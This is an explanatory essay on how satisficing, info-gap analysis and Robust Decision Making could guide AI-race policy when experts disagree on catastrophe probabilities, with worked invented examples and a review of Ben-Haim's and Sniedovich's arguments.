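# Satisficing thresholds and who defines acceptable outcomes in AI competition

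## Choosing AI competition policy without agreed probabilities

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough by a stated standard, instead of the best one. When countries or companies compete to build advanced AI, the standard might be the highest chance of catastrophe a government will tolerate, or the largest lead it will let a rival hold. Analysts use satisficing when they cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, but someone still has to choose the standard, and that choice can determine the policy.

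Suppose two advisers to the American government accept the same model of a race with China and the same data. (The numbers here are invented.) In the model, racing at full speed carries an 8% chance of catastrophe and keeps the United States ahead. A slowdown agreed with China carries a 0.5% chance and gives up most of the American lead. The first adviser tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe, which rules out racing, so they recommend the slowdown. The second tolerates 15%, which allows both policies, and recommends racing because it keeps the lead. Since the advisers already agree on the data and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, more data will not resolve their disagreement.

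Real advisers are worse off, because they also disagree about what kind of race they are in.

### Race structures

A race structure is a description of who competes, what each competitor wants, what each can observe, and how speed affects safety. At least four are plausible for AI:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down.
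- In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or a coordination game, each side would slow down if it were sure the other would.
- In a lopsided race, one side is far ahead, and the leader has less reason to hurry than the laggard.
- In a hidden race, the sides cannot see each other's progress, so neither can tell in time whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

A small change in payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, receives A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates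 comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. In the coordination game, mutual caution is stable once both sides expect it. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 15 and a coordination game when c is 17.

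Against a rival who is already accelerating, though, c makes no difference in this model, because a country incurs it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to make a much gloomier argument. If a catastrophe would harm all competitors equally, that harm drops out of each one's decision, and firms race even when they expect to lose money. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap*, which assumes that states put survival first. They think a race to superintelligence raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI so much that the states face a trust dilemma.

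*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives several of these structures from a single model, in which a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends most on how bad losing control of the AI would be, compared with the value of winning safely. The following thresholds come from the paper's formulas and assume two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty the paper plots. Racing is the only stable outcome when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, the leader also pauses while the laggard races over some range of harm.

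*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of safety. The paper compares all-out racing with pacing, in which the leader at some point stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. At moderate risk, either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, only pacing is. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

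So the structure depends on quantities such as how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it is partly a value judgment, which measurement can't settle.

### Deep uncertainty and expected value

Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of decision-making under deep uncertainty, describes a scale of uncertainty. Near the top, people can put odds on what might happen, as an insurer does. Further down, they can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each one is. At the bottom, they do not know which possibilities they have missed. AI competition sits somewhere in the lower half because analysts can list race structures, as above, but have no accepted way to rank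 them by likelihood, and the list may be incomplete.

The usual method of policy analysis is expected-value maximization. The analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each policy, and recommends the policy with the highest total. For example, a country might be deciding whether to build superintelligence while its rival holds back. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building beats a mutual pause only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%, where a 90% chance of gaining 1 offsets a 10% chance of losing 9. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the break-even point is 1%. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this arithmetic to locate the point where the race turns into a stag hunt.

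To use the rule, the country has to know which side of 10% it is on. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the question of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to AI researchers. The answers to one version of it, which Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, tabulates, came from 1,321 people. The middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A government that used the median would build, and a government that used the mean would hold back, on the strength of the same answers. (The researchers were asked about future AI in general, so treating their answers as the risk of one policy is already a stretch.)

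When the possible loss is enormous, the expected loss from a policy is roughly the size of that loss times its probability. Two experts who put the probability at 0.1% and 10% therefore disagree a hundredfold about the largest term in the calculation. Estimating the smaller terms more carefully, such as the economic gains from reaching advanced AI a year earlier, cannot compensate for that disagreement.

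A government would find it hard to tell which experts to trust on this question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on it, which makes their calibration hard to check. Their answers also vary with the wording. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself put the probability at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Asking AI models does not help much either. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with far less spread, but thinks the models were probably repeating published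 human estimates.

Disagreement about probabilities does not show that expected-value reasoning is wrong. An official who has settled on a probability of 3% can put it into the formula and act on the result, but will have difficulty justifying the decision to a colleague, a legislature or a foreign government that has settled on 30%. Leaving out the disputed number does not solve the problem. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that regulators may seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis if they push catastrophes to its margins because they cannot quantify them.

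### From satisficing to robust satisficing

The idea of aiming for "good enough" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon doubted that people facing complicated choices can do the calculations that economic theory requires, and he described a simpler method. In his example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon called this amount an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychologists, and in a companion paper of 1956 he used the word "satisfice" for the behaviour.

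The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller with no good offers eventually sells. Simon worked out how to set the best possible acceptance price and found that the seller would need almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. Sellers without that information start high and adjust as offers arrive. A government setting a limit on catastrophe also lacks the probabilities, but it cannot watch a run of catastrophes and adjust.

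In AI policy, the counterpart of the aspiration level is a performance floor, the worst outcome that still counts as acceptable. For risk and other quantities where less is better, the floor is an upper limit, such as "no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe."

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose a way to use such a floor when the probabilities are in doubt. The decision maker first decides what outcome is good enough, then looks for the option that produces it "under the widest set of circumstances". This is robust satisficing, and despite the name it differs a good deal from what Simon's house seller does. The seller considers offers in sequence and stops at the first acceptable one, whereas the robust satisficer compares all the available options and maximizes the range of assumptions under which the floor is met.

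Suppose, for example, that the floor is a 5% chance of catastrophe and that three policies are under consideration. Of the four race structures, continued racing meets the floor in one, a unilateral pause in two, and a joint slowdown with inspections in three. A satisficer of Simon's kind who considers the unilateral pause first, and who believes in one of the two structures where it works, adopts it and stops searching. A robust satisficer tests all three policies and chooses the joint slowdown, without deciding which structure is the true one. Counting structures is a crude measure of range. The two main improvements are info-gap analysis, which measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy misses the floor, and methods such as RAND's Robust Decision Making, which test policies across many simulated futures.

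### Five choices inside "acceptable"

A fully specified floor might require, for example, that at least nine in ten forecasters estimate no more than a 1% chance, through 2050, that AI kills over a tenth of the people alive. Whoever sets such a floor must choose which outcome to measure, for whom, at what level, over what period, and with how much confidence.

The choice of outcome alone can move the estimated probability from a few percent to more than half. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*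 (2026) considered harms between these two levels, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale within five years. Roussel and colleagues chose 15%, higher than the extinction forecasts that are often around 5%, because they also count outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. A floor can also concern something other than harm, such as how far one competitor's AI is ahead of another's (the capability gap).

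An outcome that is acceptable to one party may be ruinous for another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and the economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the losses to society. Under Simon's rule for groups, an option is satisfactory only if it meets a separate minimum for each member. The rule is attractive for a contest between the United States and China that could affect several billion other people, but Simon was clear that such an option may not exist.

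Public debate focuses on the level of acceptable risk, such as 1% or 15%. Simon's remark about falling aspirations is a warning here. If every available policy carries a 6% risk, a government that began with a 1% limit will be tempted to raise it to 10% and claim that 10% was always acceptable.

The period that a risk limit covers is easy to overlook. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of the larger catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That risk just meets a 1% limit if the period ends in 2030, but is ten times the limit if it ends in 2100. The two advisers at the start of this section might not disagree if one meant a yearly risk and the other meant the risk over a longer period, since a 1% chance each year compounds to about 15% over sixteen years.

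The remaining choice is confidence, meaning whose estimates have to satisfy the limit. In the answers Kauk tabulates, the median researcher's estimate of 5% is well below a 15% limit, but the mean is slightly above it, and one in twenty researchers gave 70% or more. An adviser who wants the limit to hold even on those highest estimates needs a far more cautious policy than one who accepts the median, although both would describe their limit as 15%.

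## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the estimate can be before a policy fails

People can compare options by how much error or bad luck each one tolerates, without assigning any probabilities. Ben-Haim (2015), in *The Paradox of Choice*, gives the example of a student who will only accept a university with at least two great physicists, and has offers from one with four and one with five. Professors sometimes leave, and the student has no idea how likely that is. But the first university could lose two and still be acceptable, while the second could lose three, so the second is the better choice if nothing else matters.

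Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, turned this kind of comparison into a general method called info-gap analysis. An info-gap is the difference between what a decision maker knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. The method began in engineering, and researchers have since used it to plan how to protect an endangered species, design container inspections at ports and study interest rates.

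### The robustness function

The analyst starts with a best estimate, ũ, of an uncertain quantity whose true value is u. The analyst then defines a series of nested sets of possible values around the estimate, U(h, ũ), where h is called the horizon of uncertainty. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and it widens as h grows. For a single number, a common choice is every value within h × s of the estimate, where s is a rough guess at the size of the error. If the estimate is 50 and s is 5, the set runs from 45 to 55 at h = 1 and from 35 to 65 at h = 3.

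These sets have no probabilities assigned to them. There is no largest set, except where a definition imposes a limit (a probability cannot exceed 100%, for example), so the analyst never has to name a worst case.

Two more ingredients complete the method. The performance function R(q, u) gives the result of policy q if the true value is u. The critical level r_c is the performance floor. The robustness of the policy is then

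ĥ(q, r_c) = the largest h at which R(q, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(h, ũ).

To calculate a policy's robustness, the analyst widens the set step by step and at each step finds the worst result the policy could give within it. The robustness, ĥ, is the value of h at which that worst result reaches the floor. If the policy misses the floor even when the estimate is correct, its robustness is zero. When the requirement is an upper limit instead of a floor, the analyst checks that the largest result in each set does not exceed it. A robust satisficer chooses the policy with the largest ĥ.

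In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim applies this to an animal looking for food. In the plotted example, the animal has one hour left before nightfall. Its current site yields exactly 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site should yield 1.1, with a rough error of 0.1, but the true figure could be well outside that range. The animal can move early, after 0.1 hours, for an estimated total of 1.09 units, or late, after 0.4 hours, for an estimated 1.06.

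Suppose it needs 0.9 units to survive the night. The early move provides enough if the new site yields at least 0.89 an hour, which is 2.1 error-widths below the estimate. The late move still provides enough if the yield is as low as 0.83, which is 2.7 error-widths below the estimate. So the late move is more robust, although its estimated total is lower.

### What happens when the floor moves

If the animal needs 1.09 units, exactly what the early move should bring in, then any shortfall at the new site is fatal. The same is true of any policy when r_c equals its estimated result R(q, ũ). If a larger error can always make things worse, widening the set by any amount lets in a value that gives a worse result, so ĥ is zero. A planner who picks the policy with the best estimated result and then counts on getting that result has no margin for error.

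Raising the floor also never increases robustness. If the worst result in a set is above a high floor, it is also above any lower floor, so the largest safe set for the lower floor is at least as large. The table gives the robustness of the animal's two options at three floors, calculated from Ben-Haim's formula.

| Energy needed | Move early | Move late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
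| 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Robustness falls in both columns as the requirement rises, but it falls more slowly for the early move. The two curves cross at a requirement of 1 unit. With the same two sites, the animal should therefore move late if it needs less than 1 unit and early if it needs more.

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, finds the same reversal in monetary policy. A central bank wants to keep some outcome y, such as the output gap (how far the economy's output is from its potential), below a limit y_c. In the model, y is the sum of the bank's policy settings, each multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the economy responds to it. The bank has only estimates of these coefficients, and such relationships can change a lot. In Ben-Haim's example from the United States, an extra percentage point of unemployment went with 0.87 points less inflation in 1961–1967, 3.34 points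 less in 1980–1983, and 1.08 points less in 1985–1993.

Two numbers describe each policy. One is its estimated outcome, ỹ. The other is its sensitivity, θ, which is how much the worst outcome rises for each unit of h. A policy that relies heavily on poorly understood coefficients has a high θ. At horizon h the worst outcome is ỹ + hθ, and setting this equal to the limit gives the robustness:

ĥ = (y_c − ỹ) / θ.

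Ben-Haim proves that the curves of two policies cross exactly when the policy with the better estimated outcome is also the more sensitive to error. The paper gives no figures for the two policies, so the ones used here are invented. An active policy has an estimated outcome of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, while a cautious policy has an estimated outcome of 1.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5. Their curves cross at a limit of 2. If the bank sets the limit at 1.6, the active policy has a robustness of 0.6 and the cautious one only 0.2. If it sets the limit at 3, the active policy has a robustness of 2 and the cautious one 3.

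The stricter limit favours the active policy because it leaves little room for error under either policy, so the choice depends mostly on which has the better estimate. When a looser limit leaves plenty of room, the choice depends on how fast errors use it up. This is not a general rule about caution, since Ben-Haim notes that the more robust policy is sometimes the more aggressive one.

As the limit passes the crossing point, the recommendation can jump between two very different policies. The recommendation also depends on whether the bank is worried about y rising too high or falling too low. If the bank wants to stop y from falling too low, the cautious policy in this example is more robust at every limit, because its estimated y is higher and it is less sensitive to error. Two officials could therefore agree on the model, the estimate and the errors, and still disagree about the policy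 because one fears an overshoot and the other a shortfall.

The sensitivities are also partly guesswork. If the active policy's θ were 0.6 instead of 1, the curves would cross at 4, and the active policy would be more robust at a limit of 3.

### Where the floor comes from

Sometimes a break-even requirement, a statute or stakeholders' demands set the floor, meaning the minimum acceptable outcome (Ben-Haim, 2010). But in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) wrote that this critical level is usually a free parameter, not "chosen irrevocably before performing the decision analysis". Decision makers use the robustness curves to see what they could demand and how safely, and often settle on a floor and a policy together, revising both as they go. Ben-Haim compares this to gambling, because they have to decide how much security to give up for how much reward.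 Ben-Haim (2010) also considers how much robustness is enough to be a value judgment.

Ben-Haim's later work with the psychologist Barry Schwartz and Cliff Dacso gives a tidier account, in which the minimum acceptable outcome is set first. They argue that robust satisficing should replace utility maximization as the standard of rational choice wherever people cannot meaningfully specify probabilities, because trying to maximize utility there may be self-deceptive.

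Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and the most persistent critic of info-gap analysis, objects to starting from the floor. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that Schwartz and colleagues assume the decision maker already knows what is good enough and offer no way to work it out. He says nobody can know this in advance, because raising the floor reduces robustness, and a sensible person would want to see by how much before committing to a floor.

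Ben-Haim had said much the same in 2001. But adjusting the floor after seeing the curves creates a problem that neither of them dwells on. When the curves cross, the choice of floor determines which policy is recommended. An official at the invented central bank who already favours the active policy only has to argue for a limit below 2. The bank could guard against this by publishing both curves with its decision, so that outsiders could see where the recommendation changes and how close the chosen limit is to that point.

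The choice of floor also decides the outcome in a national-security case in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020). Before the American raid on Abbottabad in Pakistan, intelligence analysts' estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living there ranged from 40% to 80%. Ben-Haim takes two analysts, one at 80% and one at 40%, and weights them 0.6 and 0.4, for a combined estimate of 64%. The president attacks if the combined estimate is above a critical probability, which Ben-Haim leaves to the user. The president would therefore attack if the critical probability were 60%, but not if it were 70%.

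The robustness of the decision not to attack is the largest percentage error, in both the estimates and the weights, that would leave the decision unchanged. At a critical probability of 70%, Ben-Haim's formula gives a robustness of about 7%. If the analysts' figures were 7% too low and the more confident analyst deserved 7% more weight, the president should have attacked. At a critical probability of 85%, the robustness is only about 22%. The calculation shows how fragile the decision is at each critical probability, but the president has to choose which one to use.

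### When the most robust policy is the likeliest to succeed

A more robust option can be less likely to succeed. As Ben-Haim writes in his slides, "Judgment of robustness is not judgment of likelihood." The university with five great physicists can lose more of them before it falls short, but it is less likely to succeed if the whole department is about to move to a rival.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly rely on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. In info-gap analysis, the hidden assumption would be that small errors are more likely than large ones.

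Ben-Haim's best answer is a group of results called proxy theorems. They give conditions under which ranking policies by robustness is the same as ranking them by their probability of meeting the floor. When the conditions hold, a decision maker who picks the most robust policy has also picked the one most likely to succeed, without ever learning how likely that is. (It might still be very unlikely, as Ben-Haim points out.)

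The simplest of these theorems has three main conditions. Only one number can be uncertain, the result of each policy must always get better or always get worse as that number rises, and neither the sets nor the true probabilities can depend on which policy is chosen. The animal's problem meets these conditions. When the animal needs 0.9 units, it survives an early move if the new site yields at least 0.89 an hour, and a late move if the site yields at least 0.83. Any yield high enough for the early move is therefore high enough for the late one. So the late move, which is more robust because its cut-off is further from the estimate, is also at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

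The central bank has several uncertain coefficients, so Ben-Haim needs another assumption. He assumes that the standardized error, which is the difference between the actual and estimated outcomes divided by θ, has the same probability distribution under every policy. The probability of staying within the limit is then the probability that the standardized error is no larger than ĥ, which cannot fall as ĥ rises. The bank does not need to know the distribution, but it must correctly judge how risky the policies are relative to each other. If it has underestimated θ for the active policy, the theorem no longer applies, and the more robust policy may be less likely to succeed.

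The theorem also usually fails when the bank wants to keep the outcome between two limits, because a policy that moves the outcome away from one limit moves it towards the other. Ben-Haim advises policymakers to decide which kind of error matters more and set a limit only on that side.

In the most general version, for a single uncertain number, the sets and the true probabilities have to be "coherent", which roughly means that knowing one would reveal something about the other. Ben-Haim argues that agents can come to use coherent sets without knowing the probabilities, because agents whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so learning or natural selection favours them. This is a reasonable account of animals that look for food every day, but it is much less help to a government in its first race to build advanced AI, which has no earlier races to learn from and may not get a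 second attempt.

Researchers disagree about how often the conditions hold. Lior Davidovitch's 2009 Technion thesis concluded that strong proxy theorems "are expected to be very rare" when several things are uncertain at once (quoted in Sniedovich 2011). Ben-Haim cites the thesis and accepts that strict conditions are needed, but argues that many important decisions still meet them, including decisions about investment, forecasting and contracts. Many of these examples meet the conditions because Ben-Haim can combine several uncertainties into a single number that affects the result in one direction.

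That is hard to do in an AI race. If the only unknown were how hard it is to control advanced AI, the simplest theorem might apply, since the difficulty would be the same whichever policy a government chose. But the result also depends on how the rival responds, and the probability of each response changes with the policy. Ben-Haim's slides use the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate this kind of uncertainty. American officials did not know how many missiles were in Cuba or what the Soviet Union intended, and the outcome depended on the decisions of both sides. In cases like this, the more robust policy's only advantage is that it tolerates a larger error in the estimate, and nobody can assume that it is more likely to succeed.

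### Is info-gap analysis just worst-case planning?

Sniedovich began a campaign against info-gap analysis in Australia at the end of 2006. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory". A main charge is that the method is a special case of maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Under maximin, a decision maker assumes the worst will happen and chooses the option whose worst result is best.

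Sniedovich proves that info-gap analysis can be restated as a maximin problem that always has the same solution. The decision maker chooses a policy and a horizon h, and scores h if the policy meets the floor at the most damaging value in U(h, ũ), or minus infinity if it does not. The highest score available for a given policy is therefore the largest h at which the policy always meets the floor, which is its robustness ĥ, and the best policy is the most robust one.

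Ben-Haim replies that worst-case planners and robust satisficers can make different choices from the same information. Suppose the invented central bank believes that h could be as high as 3. The worst outcome is then 4 under the active policy and 3 under the cautious one, so a worst-case planner chooses the cautious policy. A robust satisficer who needs to stay below 1.6 chooses the active policy, which meets that limit over a wider range of errors. The planner has to say how large the errors could be, while the satisficer has to say what outcome is needed. Ben-Haim accepts that an outside observer can always describe one kind of choice as the other by picking a suitable h or limit afterwards.

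Sniedovich applies maximin to a specially built score, whereas Ben-Haim's worst-case planner applies it to the outcome itself, so the two are arguing about different things. Sniedovich's proof holds, and it undermines the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap theory is "radically different" from all current theories of decision under uncertainty, but it does not show that the method gives bad advice. Worst-case planning and robust satisficing also require different knowledge, which matters for AI policy. If the chance of catastrophe under every policy could be anything up to 100%, the worst case is the same for all of them, and a worst-case planner has no basis for choosing. A robust satisficer who has set a limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe may still be able to rank them.

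Ben-Haim's reply does reveal a weakness in info-gap analysis, however, which is that it doesn't account for how far a policy misses the floor. The robust satisficer at the central bank chooses the active policy knowing that it will do worse than the cautious one if the errors are large. Ignoring the size of a miss may be tolerable for an output gap, but it is harder to accept for a limit on catastrophe, where reaching 2% when the limit is 1% is very different from reaching 60%. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related doubt by asking what justifies satisficing over an optimizing rule that also accounts for robustness.

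### Is the analysis too local?

Sniedovich's other main objection, which is more damaging, is that values far enough from the estimate have no effect on the answer. The analyst widens the sets around the estimate only until they include a value where the policy fails, and Sniedovich calls the region beyond that point a "No Man's Land". Mathematicians have used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since about 1960 to study small disturbances around a value they know fairly well, but Ben-Haim recommends it for situations where the estimate may be very poor.

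Suppose, as an invented example, that an uncertain quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the best estimate is 20. Policy A meets the floor only between 10 and 30. Policy B meets it everywhere except between 24 and 26. The nearest failure is 10 away from the estimate for policy A and 4 away for policy B, so info-gap analysis recommends policy A, even though it works over only a fifth of the range and policy B works over 98% of it. If the estimate had been 70, policy A would have had no robustness and the analysis would have recommended policy B. Sniedovich gives a similar example with a single policy, which is robust, fragile or completely unreliable depending on where the estimate lies.

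Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually grow without limit. This does not answer the objection, since the calculation still stops at the first failure, however large the later sets are. He also replies that analysts can use a best estimate without believing it. They are asking how wrong the estimate can be before a policy fails, and a large margin is reassuring even if nobody trusts the estimate much. This is a fair description of the method, which works well when the robustness is large compared with any error that people take seriously. But when every policy has small robustness, ranking policies by robustness amounts to assuming that the truth is near the estimate. Ben-Haim also concedes that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision.

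The objection is much weaker in the simple cases that the first proxy theorem covers. If the estimated yield of the animal's new site were 1.3 instead of 1.1, the robustness of both moves would rise by 2, and the late move would still be more robust whenever the animal needed 0.9 units. Each move fails below a single cut-off and succeeds above it, so there are no isolated pockets of failure to mislead the analyst, and the estimate doesn't affect which move ranks higher as long as both have some robustness. Sniedovich accepts that local and overall robustness can agree in one-dimensional problems like this, but considers such problems trivial.

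The locality objection still holds for AI competition as a whole. The estimates are so far apart that the starting point matters. An analyst who starts from the AI researchers' median finds plenty of room under a 15% limit on the chance of catastrophe, while one who starts from their mean finds none. Differences between race structures are also hard to express as distances. An analyst can say how far an estimate of the harm from losing control of AI would have to fall before a mutual pause broke down, but it is much less clear how far a trust dilemma is from a hidden race, or whether that is further than a 20% error in the estimated harm. Since the ranking of policies can depend on how the analyst scales one kind of error against another, two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same model.

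Info-gap analysis is therefore most useful for narrower questions, where officials accept a model of the race but doubt one number in it. It can still help with the broader question if the analyst repeats the calculation from several very different estimates. If the same policy is the most robust every time, its ranking does not depend on any one estimate. Otherwise, the analyst needs a method that tests each policy across the whole range of plausible futures, including those far from anyone's best estimate.

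## Counting the futures in which a policy is acceptable

An analyst who does not trust any best estimate can simulate each policy in many futures and count how often the result is acceptable. Each future is a complete set of assumptions about things like how hard advanced AI is to control, how a rival responds to a slowdown, and how well inspections work. The most robust policy is the one that meets the performance floor in the largest share of futures.

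If S is the set of futures and R(q, s) is the result of policy q in future s, then

robustness of q = (number of futures in S with R(q, s) ≥ r_c) / (number of futures in S),

where r_c is the floor, as before. For an upper limit, such as a maximum chance of catastrophe, the analyst counts the futures in which the result is no higher than the limit.

Counting futures can reverse the advice of info-gap analysis. In the earlier example with values from 0 to 100, info-gap analysis favoured policy A, which works only from 10 to 30, over policy B, which fails only between 24 and 26. A count of futures spread evenly over the whole range favours policy B, whatever the best estimate is.

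When there are several floors, a policy is acceptable in a future only if it meets all of them, so the analyst uses the same formula but counts only the futures in which R₁ ≥ r₁, R₂ ≥ r₂ and so on all hold. Scores on the separate floors can be a poor guide to this joint score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast policy keeps the chance of catastrophe within its limit in 70 of 100 futures and the capability gap within its limit in 60, but does both in only 30. A moderate policy meets each limit in 55 futures and both in 50. The fast policy does better on either limit alone, but the moderate policy is more robust when both must hold.

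### From "best" to "good enough"

Counting methods of this kind go back to the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s for people who have no idea how likely the possible states of the world are. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, the decision maker considers every possible assignment of probabilities to those states and weights each assignment equally. They then choose the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of assignments.

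Suppose AI will be either easy or hard to control. Racing is worth 10 if control is easy and 0 if it is hard, while a pause with light inspections is worth 6 either way. (These numbers are invented too.) If p is the probability that control is hard, racing has an expected value of 10 − 10p, which is more than 6 when p is below 40%. Racing is therefore best for 40% of the possible values of p and pausing for the other 60%, so the pause ranks higher under the domain criterion.

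Starr thought a rule based on a single set of probabilities depended too much on which set someone chose. But his domain criterion is still based on which option is best under each set. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed around 2000, is a method for finding policies that do reasonably well. Lempert has cited Starr's criterion as an inspiration, and people have since applied its name to the newer idea as well. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues use "Starr's domain criterion" for the share of futures in which an option meets a threshold.

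*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) describes RDM as a loop. Analysts start with a few candidate policies and simulate each one in anywhere from a few hundred to several million futures. They then use an algorithm to find the conditions under which each policy misses its thresholds, a step known as scenario discovery. They redesign the policies to address those weaknesses and test them again.

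Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with an early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The model simulated a varied population of energy users whose decisions affected the economy and, through it, each other's later decisions. Data fixed some inputs, such as the carbon concentration before industrialization, but gave only a range for others. The possible combinations were too many to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and compared the policies in each future. In the last step of RDM, the analyst searches the full range of assumptions for counterexamples to the recommendation.

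They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper at scale or people learned about them by adopting them. This kind of result is more useful than a score alone, because officials can see what they would have to believe to prefer each policy.

The chapter *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how seven American states later used RDM to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. There is little direct evidence that it does so over the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies look at how people use and perceive the tools, since nobody can yet observe the results of policies meant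 to work over many decades. For now, the case for counting acceptable futures depends mostly on the reasoning behind it.

### Absolute floors and limits on regret

RDM analysts usually judge a policy by its regret, the difference between its result in a given future and the best result any policy could have had there. Some express this difference as a fraction of the best possible result. Water planners had a similar idea earlier. In *Robustness of Water Resources Systems*, Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982) proposed measuring how likely a project's cost is to stay within a set proportion of the lowest possible cost, which is the cost of a system designed for the conditions that actually occur.

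Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in their 2003 book on RDM, define a robust strategy as one with "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM's authors do not say what counts as small, and presumably leave that to the decision maker. A worked example in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, lecture notes for the university course CEVE 421/521, shows how much this can matter. It gives the regret of three options in three futures:

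| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Option Y | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Option Z | 11 | 1 | 0 |

If "small" means a regret of at most 1, option Z passes in two futures and each of the others passes in one. If it means at most 7, option Y passes in all three and each of the others passes in two. The two rules that the notes themselves compare need no such limit, but they also put different options first. Option Y has the lowest maximum regret, at 7, and option Z has the lowest average regret, at 4.

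More seriously, a limit on regret can allow policies that will probably lead to catastrophe. In an invented example, AI is so hard to control that the chance of catastrophe is 60% under a joint slowdown, 62% under a unilateral pause and 64% under continued racing. No policy has a regret of more than 4 percentage points, so a regret limit of 5 points would allow all three, while an absolute limit of 1% on the chance of catastrophe would allow none.

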